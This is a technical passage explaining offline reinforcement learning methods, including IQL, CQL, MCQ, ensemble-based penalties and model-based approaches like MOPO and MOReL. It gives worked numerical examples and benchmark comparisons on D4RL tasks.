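All the methods so far except BCQL can use the Q-network to evaluate actions that are not in the log, and rely on the constraint to keep those actions similar to recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced, never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. It has to estimate the value of the best recorded action in each state, which is difficult because in most problems each exact state appears only once.

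IQL trains a second network, V(s), on the Q-values of recorded actions, with a loss that weights errors unevenly. Ordinary regression minimizes the average of (Q(s,a) − V(s))², which makes V(s) the mean of those Q-values. IQL multiplies the squared error by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V. With τ above 0.5, V(s) converges to a value above the mean, called the τ-*expectile*.

For stable patients in the hospital example, sending the patient home is worth 4 and observation is worth 10. If both are equally common in the log, V depends on τ as follows:

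| τ | V(stable) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.94 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action. Surgery does not affect V at any τ. The Q-network then learns from r + γV(s′). With τ = 0.9, drug A's value becomes −1 + 0.9 × 9.4 = 7.46, a little below the correct 8.

IQL fits Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the outcomes of each action, and uses the lopsided error only for V, which compares actions. Dropping V and applying the lopsided error directly to the Bellman update would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by chance. For example, an action that gains 100 one time in ten and otherwise loses 20 has an average outcome of −8, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is +40.

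IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, with each action weighted by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). With β = 0 this is plain imitation, and a larger β favours actions with higher values. In the example, β = 0.5 gives observation about 20 times the weight of sending the patient home, so the policy chooses observation 95 per cent of the time.

IQL's main advantage is in stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on D4RL's ant mazes, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. In the larger mazes, few or no recorded episodes follow a good route from start to finish. IQL averaged 63 over six datasets, compared with 27 for TD3+BC and 17 for imitation. A high τ was crucial in the mazes, where they used 0.9. They used 0.7 for the running robots, on which IQL was only slightly better than TD3+BC.

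### Scores after tuning

Some of these gaps reflect engineering details. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added several to TD3+BC and called the result ReBRAC. It uses deeper networks, layer normalization and, on some tasks, larger batches of data. It also puts a distance penalty into the Bellman update, with a weight separate from the one in the policy's objective. If a′ is the policy's next action and â′ the recorded one, the Q-network learns from

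r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²]

Tarasov and colleagues tuned all three methods in the table below on four random seeds and then scored them on ten new ones.

| Average normalized score | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Ant mazes (6 datasets) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 76.8 |
| Robotic hand (12 datasets) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC's tuning relied on runs in the simulator, and its scores varied a good deal between seeds and datasets. In the two largest mazes, the standard deviation between seeds was about 25. Without the expert datasets, its average for the robotic hand falls to 25.5.

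PARS, a later method from *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, also builds on TD3+BC and matches or exceeds the best earlier scores across the D4RL tasks tested. It addresses the straight-line extrapolation described earlier. It trains the Q-network to assign the lowest possible value to impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, so that estimates tend to slope downwards outside the data. It also multiplies the rewards by a constant, which, together with layer normalization, makes the network distinguish more sharply between recorded and unfamiliar actions.

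### A crude stand-in for uncertainty

How often the behaviour policy took an action is only a rough guide to how much can be learned about that action from the log. Drug D accounts for 10 per cent of treatments in a log of 10,000 patients, so 1,000 patients received it. In a log of 20 patients, the same percentage would mean only two. A constraint based on frequencies treats D identically in both logs.

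Buckman and colleagues make this point formally by comparing two families of pessimistic algorithms. *Uncertainty-aware* algorithms subtract an estimate of how wrong each value could be, which shrinks as data accumulate. *Proximal* algorithms subtract a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, which does not shrink. For rewards between 0 and 1, their proximal penalty is

α × (distance between π and the recorded policy) / (1 − γ)²

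where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, and α sets the strength.

In a single choice between C and D, with γ = 0 and a reward of 1 for a cure, switching every patient to D raises the average reward from 0.53 to 0.80, a gain of 0.27. The new policy is at a distance of 0.9 from the physicians' policy, so the penalty is 0.9α. If α is above 0.3, the penalty exceeds the gain and the algorithm copies the physicians, even with ten million records. An uncertainty-aware algorithm can instead compare lower confidence bounds, using the 95 per cent margin from the inequality given earlier. With 10,000 patients, the bounds are about 0.76 for D and 0.49 for C, so it picks D. With 20 patients, if D cured both of its two and C cured nine of its 18, the bounds are 0.04 for D and 0.18 for C, so it stays with C.

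Buckman and colleagues show that a proximal penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty-aware one that assumes the worst about every departure from recorded behaviour, as if the log held no information about any action's value. They conclude that an algorithm with any better estimate of uncertainty will do better, and that proximal algorithms may never reach the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Even a small penalty can reduce the algorithm to imitation, which happens whenever α is at least 1 − γ, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Their grid experiments fitted these predictions, using logs of up to 200,000 steps from a policy that acted optimally half the time and at random otherwise. In one of the four simplified Atari games they tested, the proximal algorithm barely improved on imitation, while an algorithm without any pessimism was nearly optimal on the same data.

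This criticism applies fully to methods such as TD3+BC, whose penalty grows with distance from the recorded actions. It applies less to methods that only restrict the policy to actions found in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if every action appears in the log often enough, BCQL excludes nothing and reaches the optimal policy. But a support threshold based on frequency ignores the amount of data. A threshold of 1 per cent would exclude a drug given to 0.5 per cent of a million patients, even though that is 5,000 people.

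A behaviour constraint can also preserve a dangerous habit. The trading desk sold crash insurance every day, so a distance penalty lowers the score of any policy that stops selling it. Staying close to the desk's recorded behaviour limits how much worse the new policy can perform than the desk, but the desk was already losing money on average without knowing it.

Buckman and colleagues still considered proximal algorithms useful for neural networks. They wrote in 2020 that the only measure of uncertainty anyone could compute for a neural network was the trivial one, which assumes the worst about every departure from the recorded behaviour.

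## Conservative Q-learning

Behaviour constraints limit which actions the policy may choose. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL, which leaves that choice open and changes the value estimates instead. CQL adds two terms to the training loss of a Q-network. The first pushes down the values of actions the policy is likely to choose, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the log. The two terms cancel for an action that is equally likely under the policy and in the log. If an action has a high estimated value but never appears in the log, only the first term applies, so its value is pushed down.

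### Building the objective

Q-learning normally trains the network to minimize the *Bellman error*, which is half the squared difference between Q(s,a) and its target, r + γQ(s′,a′), averaged over the rows of the log. The hospital's log has no rows for surgery on stable patients, so the Bellman error is the same whether the network's value of surgery for them is 20 or −5.

CQL adds a *push-down term* to its loss to bring such values down. The term is the average Q-value of actions drawn from a distribution ν(a|s), multiplied by a constant α that sets its strength. The distribution ν is the current policy or something close to it. Training minimizes the total loss, so it lowers Q most where ν is largest.

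By itself, the push-down term would also lower the values of good actions with plenty of data. CQL therefore subtracts a *push-up term*, α times the average Q-value of the recorded actions. The full objective is

α × [average Q under ν − average Q of recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The policy changes during training, so ν has to change with it. Kumar and colleagues choose ν as the distribution with the highest average Q-value plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The average Q under ν, including the bonus, then equals

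log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

where the sum runs over all actions. This "log-sum-exp" replaces the average under ν in the main version of CQL. When one action stands out, it is close to that action's Q-value.

Suppose the Q-values for a stable patient are 4 for going home, 10 for observation and a mistaken 20 for surgery. The log-sum-exp is 20.00005. If physicians sent half of these patients home and observed the other half, the recorded actions have an average Q-value of 7, and the penalty is about 13α. A small training step changes each value in proportion to π_b(a|s) − ν(a|s), so it lowers the value of surgery with a weight of almost 1 and raises the value of each recorded action with a weight of about a half. Once the value of surgery has fallen to 5, its probability under ν is below 1 per cent and the penalty barely lowers it further.

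A robot has infinitely many actions, so CQL estimates the sum over actions from ten random actions and ten drawn from the current policy. These estimates were noisy for a robotic hand with 24 joints. On that task, a variant that samples from the previous policy trained more steadily. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for moving from offline to online training, builds on a simpler form of CQL that averages Q over actions drawn from the policy.

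### Training and the choice of α

The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of rows from the log.
2. Compute the target for each row. The Atari version uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and the robot version uses the Q-value of an action drawn from the current policy.
3. Adjust the Q-network by a small step that reduces the full objective.
4. In the robot version, adjust the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, at about a tenth of the Q-network's learning rate.

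CQL adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm. Unlike BCQ and BEAR, it needs no separate model of the behaviour policy.

Choosing α is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical range of 1 to 10 for a fixed α. Kumar and colleagues also tried setting a budget τ for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average recorded Q-value. Training raises α when the difference exceeds τ and lowers it when it is smaller. This worked much better than a fixed α in the ant mazes. In one large maze, the robot reached the goal in 15 per cent of episodes, compared with 2 per cent when α was fixed at 5.

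The budget τ also needs careful tuning. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell as low as −1 million. With τ = 10, some Q-values on human demonstrations rose above 1 million. Kumar and colleagues settled on 5 for the human demonstrations and 10 for the running robots. They chose these values by checking the predicted Q-values on the log, without running the policy, and a hospital could do the same.

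### One decision, worked through

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when there is only one state and one decision. The target for each action is then its average recorded reward, r̂(a). If ν is fixed, the part of the objective that involves action a is

α[ν(a) − π_b(a)]Q(a) + ½π_b(a)[Q(a) − r̂(a)]²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by π_b(a) gives

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α(ν(a)/π_b(a) − 1)

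CQL lowers an action's value if the policy takes it more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises it if the policy takes it less often. The correction depends on the density ratio ν(a)/π_b(a).

Take drugs C and D from the previous section. Suppose the learned policy reverses the physicians' proportions and α = 0.1.

| | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the log | 90% | 10% |
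| Share under the learned policy | 10% | 90% |
| Average recorded reward | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CQL's correction | +0.09 | −0.80 |
| Q-value after correction | 0.59 | 0.00 |

C now has the higher value, although the log contains 1,000 patients who received D.

Averaged over the actions the policy takes, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.71. This average always equals α times a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the *chi-squared divergence*:

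Σ ν(a)[ν(a)/π_b(a) − 1] = Σ [ν(a) − π_b(a)]² / π_b(a)

Expanding the square on the right gives Σ ν²/π_b − 2Σν + Σπ_b. Probabilities sum to 1, so this equals Σ ν²/π_b − 1, which is the left-hand side. In the example, the divergence is 0.64/0.1 + 0.64/0.9 = 7.11, and multiplying by α gives 0.71 again. The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. Because the divergence divides by π_b(a), shifting probability onto an action that the log rarely contains greatly increases the penalty, which matters for rare harms as well as for thin data.

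The table shows CQL's values for a fixed ν, but in training the policy responds to them. As it moves back towards C, the penalty on D shrinks. If p is the share of patients who receive D, the policy settles where

0.5 + 0.3p − α(p − 0.1)²/0.09

is highest. With α = 0.1, that is p = 0.235. The policy cures 57 per cent of patients, compared with 53 per cent for the physicians and 80 per cent if everyone received D. Only with α at 0.015 or below does everyone receive D.

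These results would be the same with ten million patients in the log. In Buckman and colleagues' terms, CQL with a fixed α is therefore a proximal algorithm, even though it acts on values. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the correction by the number of times the action appears in the log, so the correction shrinks as data accumulate. Their experiments used the ordinary form.

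### Six theorems and their conditions

Kumar and colleagues proved six theorems about CQL, mainly for Q-functions stored in a table. The analysis assumes that the recorded behaviour gives every action some probability in every recorded state. Otherwise the density ratio is infinite and the formula has no finite solution. The assumption fails when medical records include no surgery on stable patients, or when a robot's data omits nearly all of its possible actions. The theorems therefore describe rarely tried actions better than untried ones.

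Theorem 3.1 concerns training with the push-down term alone. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability no action in a recorded state has an estimate above its true value. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. However, the penalty also lowers the estimates for well-recorded actions. In the drug example, this version lowers the estimate for D by 0.9 and for C by 0.01.

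The push-up term gives a tighter bound, but only on the average value of the policy's actions (Theorem 3.2). The theorem requires ν to equal the policy under evaluation. Individual estimates can still be too high. In the example, C's estimate of 0.59 is too high, although the policy's estimated value is 0.06, well below its true value of 0.77. Kumar and colleagues also show that the push-up term must use the recorded behaviour, because with any other distribution CQL could overestimate some policy's value.

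The α that Theorem 3.2 requires is proportional to the sampling error divided by the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the recorded behaviour. It therefore grows without limit as the policy approaches that behaviour, and no α gives a safety margin to a policy that copies the log exactly. If the trading desk's new policy keeps selling crash insurance every day, the ratio of its probability of selling to the recorded probability is 1 and the correction is 0, so CQL still values the position at its misleading recorded average.

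In the practical algorithm, ν comes from exp(Q) and the policy lags behind ν. Theorem 3.3 shows that, ignoring sampling error, the policy's value is still a lower bound if the policy stays close enough to ν. The permitted distance is the chi-squared divergence between ν and the recorded behaviour, divided by the largest density ratio. If ν gives D to 90 per cent of patients, the limit is 7.11/9 = 0.79, where 1 is the greatest possible distance. If ν gives D to 20 per cent, the limit is 0.11/2 = 0.06. The policy has a low learning rate because of this theorem.

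Theorem 3.4 shows that CQL is *gap-expanding*. For a large enough α, the difference in average learned value between recorded actions and actions drawn from ν is greater than the true difference. A network error then has to be larger to give an unfamiliar action the highest value. To test this, Kumar and colleagues compared the value of each recorded action with the highest value among randomly drawn actions. On two Hopper datasets, the recorded action generally had the higher value under CQL, while a random action generally did under BEAR. On the expert data, BEAR's gap kept growing as training continued, and its policy eventually got worse.

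The policy that CQL finds maximizes the return estimated from the log minus α/(1 − γ) times the average chi-squared divergence from the recorded behaviour (Theorem 3.5). CQL therefore imposes a behaviour constraint indirectly. Theorem 3.6 guarantees that, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is at most ζ below that of the recorded behaviour, where ζ is a sampling-error term minus the improvement measured on the log. The sampling-error term grows with the number of actions, with the divergence and with 1/(1 − γ)², and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. The theorem guarantees an actual improvement only if the improvement on the log exceeds this term.

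Kumar and colleagues extended the lower bound to linear functions and, under simplifying assumptions, to neural networks. They left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work, so experiments were needed to test whether the bound holds in practice.

### Predicted and actual returns

Running the learned policy in a simulator lets one compare its actual return with the prediction, as Kumar and colleagues did for three Hopper datasets. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual discounted return, so a negative number is an underestimate.

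| Hopper dataset | CQL | Push-down term only | BEAR | Lowest of 20 Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |

Only the two versions of CQL avoided overestimates. As the theory predicts, CQL was less pessimistic with the push-up term than without it. The push-up term also improved the policy, raising the return on the medium dataset from 1,028 to 1,866. The test covers only average returns on one simulated robot, so it is good evidence that CQL removes the overestimates caused by unfamiliar actions but provides little evidence about rare losses.

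### Benchmark results

CQL's largest gains came on datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. The baselines included imitation, soft actor-critic, BEAR and two versions of BRAC, another method with a behaviour constraint.

| Dataset | Best other method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |
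| Hopper, mixed | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 11.3 | 26.7 |
| Medium ant maze, play | 0 | 61.2 |
| Medium ant maze, diverse | 8.0 | 53.7 |
| Large ant maze, play | 0 | 15.8 |
| Large ant maze, diverse | 0 | 14.9 |

The constrained methods probably did so badly on the mixed data because copying a mixture of random and expert behaviour means acting at random much of the time. On data from a single policy, CQL scored about the same as the best earlier method. On Walker2d's medium dataset, for instance, CQL scored 79.2 and BRAC scored 81.3.

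*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) explains that the ant receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. A maze score is therefore the percentage of successful episodes. In the "play" data, the recorded ants head for hand-picked places other than the goal, and in the "diverse" data, their start and destination are both random. On the large mazes, no other method in the comparison ever reached the goal.

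Results for the robotic hand were weaker. CQL was generally better than imitation on human demonstrations, but most of its scores on these tasks were below 10. On one pen task, where the data came partly from an imitation policy, plain imitation scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3.

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with two earlier algorithms, QR-DQN and REM, on five Atari games, using 1 per cent of the experience that an online agent had collected while learning. In Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, QR-DQN 384 and REM 343. In Breakout, CQL scored 61 and the better of the other two scored 11. The gaps were much smaller in Seaquest (779 against 673) and Asterix (592 against 387). With 10 per cent of the data, CQL still led in Pong, Breakout and Q*bert but fell slightly behind in Seaquest and Asterix. Kumar and colleagues fixed α at 4 for the smaller datasets and 1 for the larger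 ones, so they had already adjusted the pessimism by hand to suit the amount of data.

### Where later methods have overtaken it

Later methods score far higher in the large mazes. They include PARS, described earlier, and BFQ, from *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which can represent more complicated policies. RSIQL, from *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026), belongs to a family of methods for reaching goals.

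CQL's scores vary from test to test. *RankQ* (2026) reports success rates for CQL of 28 per cent on the play data and 10 per cent on the diverse data. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) lists CQL scores of 24.8 and 21.2, and improves on them by letting the penalty's strength vary from state to state.

| Large ant maze | Play | Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, original scores | 15.8 | 14.9 |
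| CQL in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| The same with a penalty that varies by state | 53.0 | 35.8 |
| RSIQL | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| PARS | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| BFQ | 88.5 | 76.1 |

Comparisons across papers are rough. For example, *AdamO* (2026) lists PARS at only 46.6 and 50.8 on the same two mazes, though even those scores are well above any of CQL's.

The differences are smaller for the running robots. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* lists averages across 12 datasets of 60.8 for CQL, 71.0 for ReBRAC and 77.3 for PARS.

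### When the penalty is too strong

The gain from varying the penalty by state suggests that a single α is too strong in some states. A neural network makes this worse because it can't change one value without affecting others. Suppose a log records drug doses of 0.8 and 1.2 units, both of which help, and the best dose is 1.0. A network fitted to these rows might correctly give 1.0 a high value. If the policy then moves to 1.0, CQL pushes that correct value down, and the estimates for 0.8 and 1.2 may fall with it, even though the log contains data for both doses.

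Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this is more pessimism than the task requires. To keep the policy away from an unfamiliar action, its value only has to be lower than that of the best recorded action. Their method, MCQ, therefore trains the value of each unfamiliar action towards

(highest Q-value among recorded actions in that state) − δ

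where δ is a small positive number. For a stable patient, the best recorded action is observation, worth 10. With δ = 0.1, MCQ assigns surgery a value of 9.9. That is much too high, since surgery is really worth −5, but the policy still chooses observation and the Bellman update still passes back the correct value of 10. Recorded actions keep their ordinary Bellman updates.

The original paper's formula for unfamiliar actions contained a mistake. Lyu and colleagues corrected it in 2024 and reported that the mistake hardly affected the theory and did not affect the practical algorithm.

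For robots, MCQ can't search every action that the behaviour policy might take. Like BCQ, it trains a generative model of the log, draws N = 10 actions from it and uses the highest of their Q-values as the target y′. The practical version leaves out δ, because the best of ten samples is usually a little below the best possible action anyway. The Q-network then minimizes

λ × (Bellman error on recorded actions) + (1 − λ) × (Q(s,a) − y′)²

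where the action a in the last term comes from the current policy. With λ = 1, this is ordinary soft actor-critic. A CQL penalty pushes an unrecorded action's value down without any floor, but MCQ stops pushing once the value reaches y′, and raises the value if it is below y′.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, MCQ's policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. They contrast this with CQL's guarantee, which allows its policy to be worse than the behaviour policy by up to ζ. However, their proof assumes that average outcomes are known exactly, while ζ includes an allowance for sampling error, so the comparison does not show that MCQ is safer on a finite log.

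They also bound the overestimate that an imperfect generative model can cause. If the model's action probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε, in the sense of half the sum of absolute differences, the target exceeds the best recorded value by at most

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) × r_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward. For ε = 0.01 and N = 10, this is 18 per cent of the highest value any policy could have. With ε = 0.001, it is 2 per cent. Since MCQ deliberately places unfamiliar actions near the top of the ranking, an error much smaller than this could put one of them first.

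MCQ's milder penalty worked better on the running robots. Over 12 datasets without pure expert data, MCQ averaged 72.8, compared with 59.1 for CQL and 59.9 for IQL. Its largest relative gains were on data from random behaviour, such as Hopper's random dataset, where MCQ scored 31.8 and CQL 7.9. On pure expert data, MCQ and CQL scored similarly for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. But Lyu and colleagues tuned λ for each dataset. Values between 0.7 and 1 generally worked, while at 0.5 or 0.3 the Q-values collapsed in their test, so MCQ can also become too pessimistic.

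MCQ's advantage did not carry over to the mazes. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* tested MCQ, tuned as its inventors recommend, on eight maze datasets. MCQ scored 27.5 on the simplest and 0 on the other seven, including several on which CQL scored above 50.

Like BCQL, MCQ uses the values of recorded actions without adjustment, however few rows support them. For the trading desk, it would value not selling crash insurance, which the desk has never tried, just below the apparent value of selling it, so the desk would keep selling.

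## Penalties based on disagreement between models

The methods described so far judge an action mainly by how often the behaviour policy took it. Buckman and colleagues wanted a penalty that also shrinks as data accumulate, but in 2020 they knew of no useful way to compute one for neural networks. One approach is to use an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same log but start from different random weights. Training pulls their estimates together where the log has many rows, but their initial differences largely remain where it has few. An algorithm can treat the spread of the estimates as a sign of thin data and subtract it from the estimated value.

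The smallest ensemble has two networks, and its standard deviation is half the gap between their estimates. If their estimates of surgery's value are 12 and 28, the mean is 20, the standard deviation is 8, and the lower bound, the mean minus the standard deviation, is 12. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to improve existing methods such as TD3+BC. During training, they shift each of the policy's actions slightly in the direction that raises the bound.

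### The lowest of N estimates

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took soft actor-critic, which normally has two Q-networks, and gave it N. In their method, SAC-N, every network learns from the target

r + γ min over j of Q_j(s′,a′)

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. The policy in turn learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high. (Both steps also include soft actor-critic's usual bonus for varied behaviour.)

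If the networks' estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N estimates is m − c_N σ on average, where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This constant is 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for 10 and 3.04 for 500. The optimizer's curse is the opposite bias, an upward one that comes from choosing the highest estimate.

Suppose the estimates for a stable patient average 10 for observation, with a spread of 0.5, and 20 for surgery, with a spread of 8:

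| Networks | Lowest estimate for observation | Lowest estimate for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 8.5 | −4.3 |

With two networks the policy still chooses surgery, but with ten it chooses observation.

Across 18 running-robot datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, 49.9 for imitation and 16.2 for ordinary soft actor-critic. It needed 10 networks for HalfCheetah and usually 20 for Walker2d, but 200 to 500 for Hopper. That may be why the lowest estimate from 20 networks was still far too high for Hopper in Kumar and colleagues' test of CQL. The networks are small and run in parallel, so even 500 took 44 seconds per thousand training steps, compared with 38 for CQL, though they used nearly four times as much memory as CQL.

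### Diversity instead of numbers

Hopper needed so many networks because, as An and colleagues found, the networks often agreed about how the value changes as the action moves away from a recorded one. Suppose two networks both value a recorded action at 10. If both estimates rise by 3 per unit of action, both networks value an action two units away at 16, and taking the minimum does not lower the estimate. If one rises by 3 per unit and the other falls by 3, the values are 16 and 4, and the minimum is 4.

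Their second method, EDAC, therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalizes similar slopes at recorded actions:

η/(N − 1) × Σ cos(∇Q_i, ∇Q_j), over all pairs of different networks

The gradient ∇Q_i points in the direction in which changing the action raises network i's estimate fastest. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weight η sets the strength of the term.

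EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same datasets with only 10 networks for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 for Hopper. Its extra term accounted for most of the improvement on some Hopper data, but weighting it too heavily lowered scores. All the scores below come from runs with 50 networks.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
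| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Mixed | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |

An and colleagues tuned N and η to the task, and the table shows how much the results can depend on these values. They also tried a more obvious remedy, rewarding the networks for disagreeing about recorded actions. On Walker2d's expert data, this gave returns of at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The penalty works only if the networks disagree much more about unfamiliar actions than about recorded ones, and this remedy increased disagreement about both.

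### Training on unfamiliar actions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the spread explicitly. Their method, PBRL, trains K networks and computes U(s,a), the standard deviation of their estimates. For a recorded row, network k learns from

r + γ[Q_k(s′,a′) − β_in U(s′,a′)]

By itself this did not prevent extrapolation error, because no row corrects the networks' values for unfamiliar actions. PBRL therefore also draws actions from the current policy and trains network k towards

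Q_k(s,a) − β_out U(s,a)

with a floor of 0. If three networks value surgery at 12, 20 and 28, the spread is 6.5. With β_out = 1, their new targets are 5.5, 13.5 and 21.5. Training starts with a large β_out and reduces it as the estimates of uncertainty improve. Setting every such target straight to 0 made the policy too pessimistic.

CQL pushes down the estimated value of any action that the policy takes more often than it appears in the log, but PBRL barely lowers the value of an action on which the networks agree. On Walker2d, the networks' estimates had only slightly more spread for recorded actions with a little noise added than for the recorded actions themselves, and much more for heavily altered or random actions. Bai and colleagues show that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the spread estimates the margin of a lower confidence bound. When values are stored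 in a table, that margin shrinks as the log gains rows for the action, which is the property Buckman and colleagues were looking for.

PBRL worked reasonably well with six or more networks. Its average score over 15 running-robot datasets was 74.4, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3+BC. SAC-N averaged 82.5 on the same datasets, but it trained for three times as many steps.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

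An ensemble can also predict what happens next instead of the total future reward. The algorithm learns a simulator from the log, and the policy then practises in it by ordinary trial and error. Such a policy tends to find places where the simulator is wrong in its favour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by lowering the simulated reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is an upper limit on the simulator's error. If u measures the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, then in the theory λ is γr_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With r_max = 10 and γ = 0.9, λ is 90. If the simulator gives a patient a 95 per cent chance of recovery and the true chance is 90 per cent, the differences sum to 0.1 and the penalty is 9, almost the largest possible reward. With this λ, a policy's penalized return in the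 simulator never exceeds its true return.

In practice nobody knows the simulator's error, so MOPO estimates it. Each network in its ensemble predicts an average next state and a standard deviation around it, and MOPO uses the largest of these standard deviations as u. This mostly measures how random the networks expect the outcome to be, rather than how much they disagree, so it can penalize an action whose results vary even if the log contains thousands of examples of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of u has no guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) shows how much λ matters for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A λ of 1 worked well, but the policy exploited the simulator's errors at 0.5 or below and became too cautious at 2 or above.

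Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement directly. They train four networks f₁ to f₄ to predict the next state and compute the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(s,a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s,a) − f_j(s,a)‖

If the largest gap between the networks' predictions exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves the policy to a stop state, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step from then on. Suppose four networks predict a patient's blood pressure after surgery as 80, 95, 110 and 130, and after observation as 118, 119, 120 and 121. The largest gaps are 50 and 3, so with a threshold of 20, the simulator treats surgery as unknown and observation as known. With κ = 10 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the stop state is worth −100, so surgery is worth its immediate reward minus 90.

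Without the stop state, policies trained in the learned simulator at first did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, but on three of the four robots they could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred updates. With the stop state, learning was stable, and the simulated return never rose far above the real one. Kidambi and colleagues report average scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO over 12 D4RL datasets.

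MOPO's softer penalty lets the policy briefly cross a poorly known region if the reward beyond it is worth the risk. Yu and colleagues took a log of HalfCheetah running and changed the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO's policy earned a return of 4,017, more than twice the return of the best episode in the log (1,809). The same algorithm without the penalty earned 2,971, and the best method with a behaviour constraint earned 1,070.

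In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) checked whether such penalties track the simulator's errors. They trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose returns the learned simulator overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real environment. One of the best penalties, the ensemble's standard deviation, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true error on Hopper, as high as on ordinary data from other policies. On HalfCheetah the correlation was only 0.61, compared with 0.82 on ordinary data, so the penalty was less reliable there for the policies it was most important to penalize. The penalties could also be small far from the logged data, which isn't necessarily a fault, because a simulator can be accurate there.

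### Why shared targets can raise an estimate

SAC-N trains all its networks towards the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this can produce a higher estimate than training without pessimism.

Suppose a log records drug doses of 0 and 1, with targets y₀ and y₁, and the networks extrapolate in a straight line. Their estimate for a dose of 2 is 2y₁ − y₀. If disagreement about what follows a dose of 0 lowers y₀ by 4.5, the estimate for a dose of 2 rises by 4.5. Subtracting a spread of 1 at a dose of 2 still leaves the estimate 3.5 too high.

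The remedy is to give each network its own target, r + γQ_i(s′,a′), and to subtract the standard deviation across networks only when the policy chooses an action. The networks' average is then the ordinary estimate, and subtracting the standard deviation can only lower it. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks. They also generated 1,000 small random problems with linear estimators, and in 221 of them shared targets raised at least one estimate.

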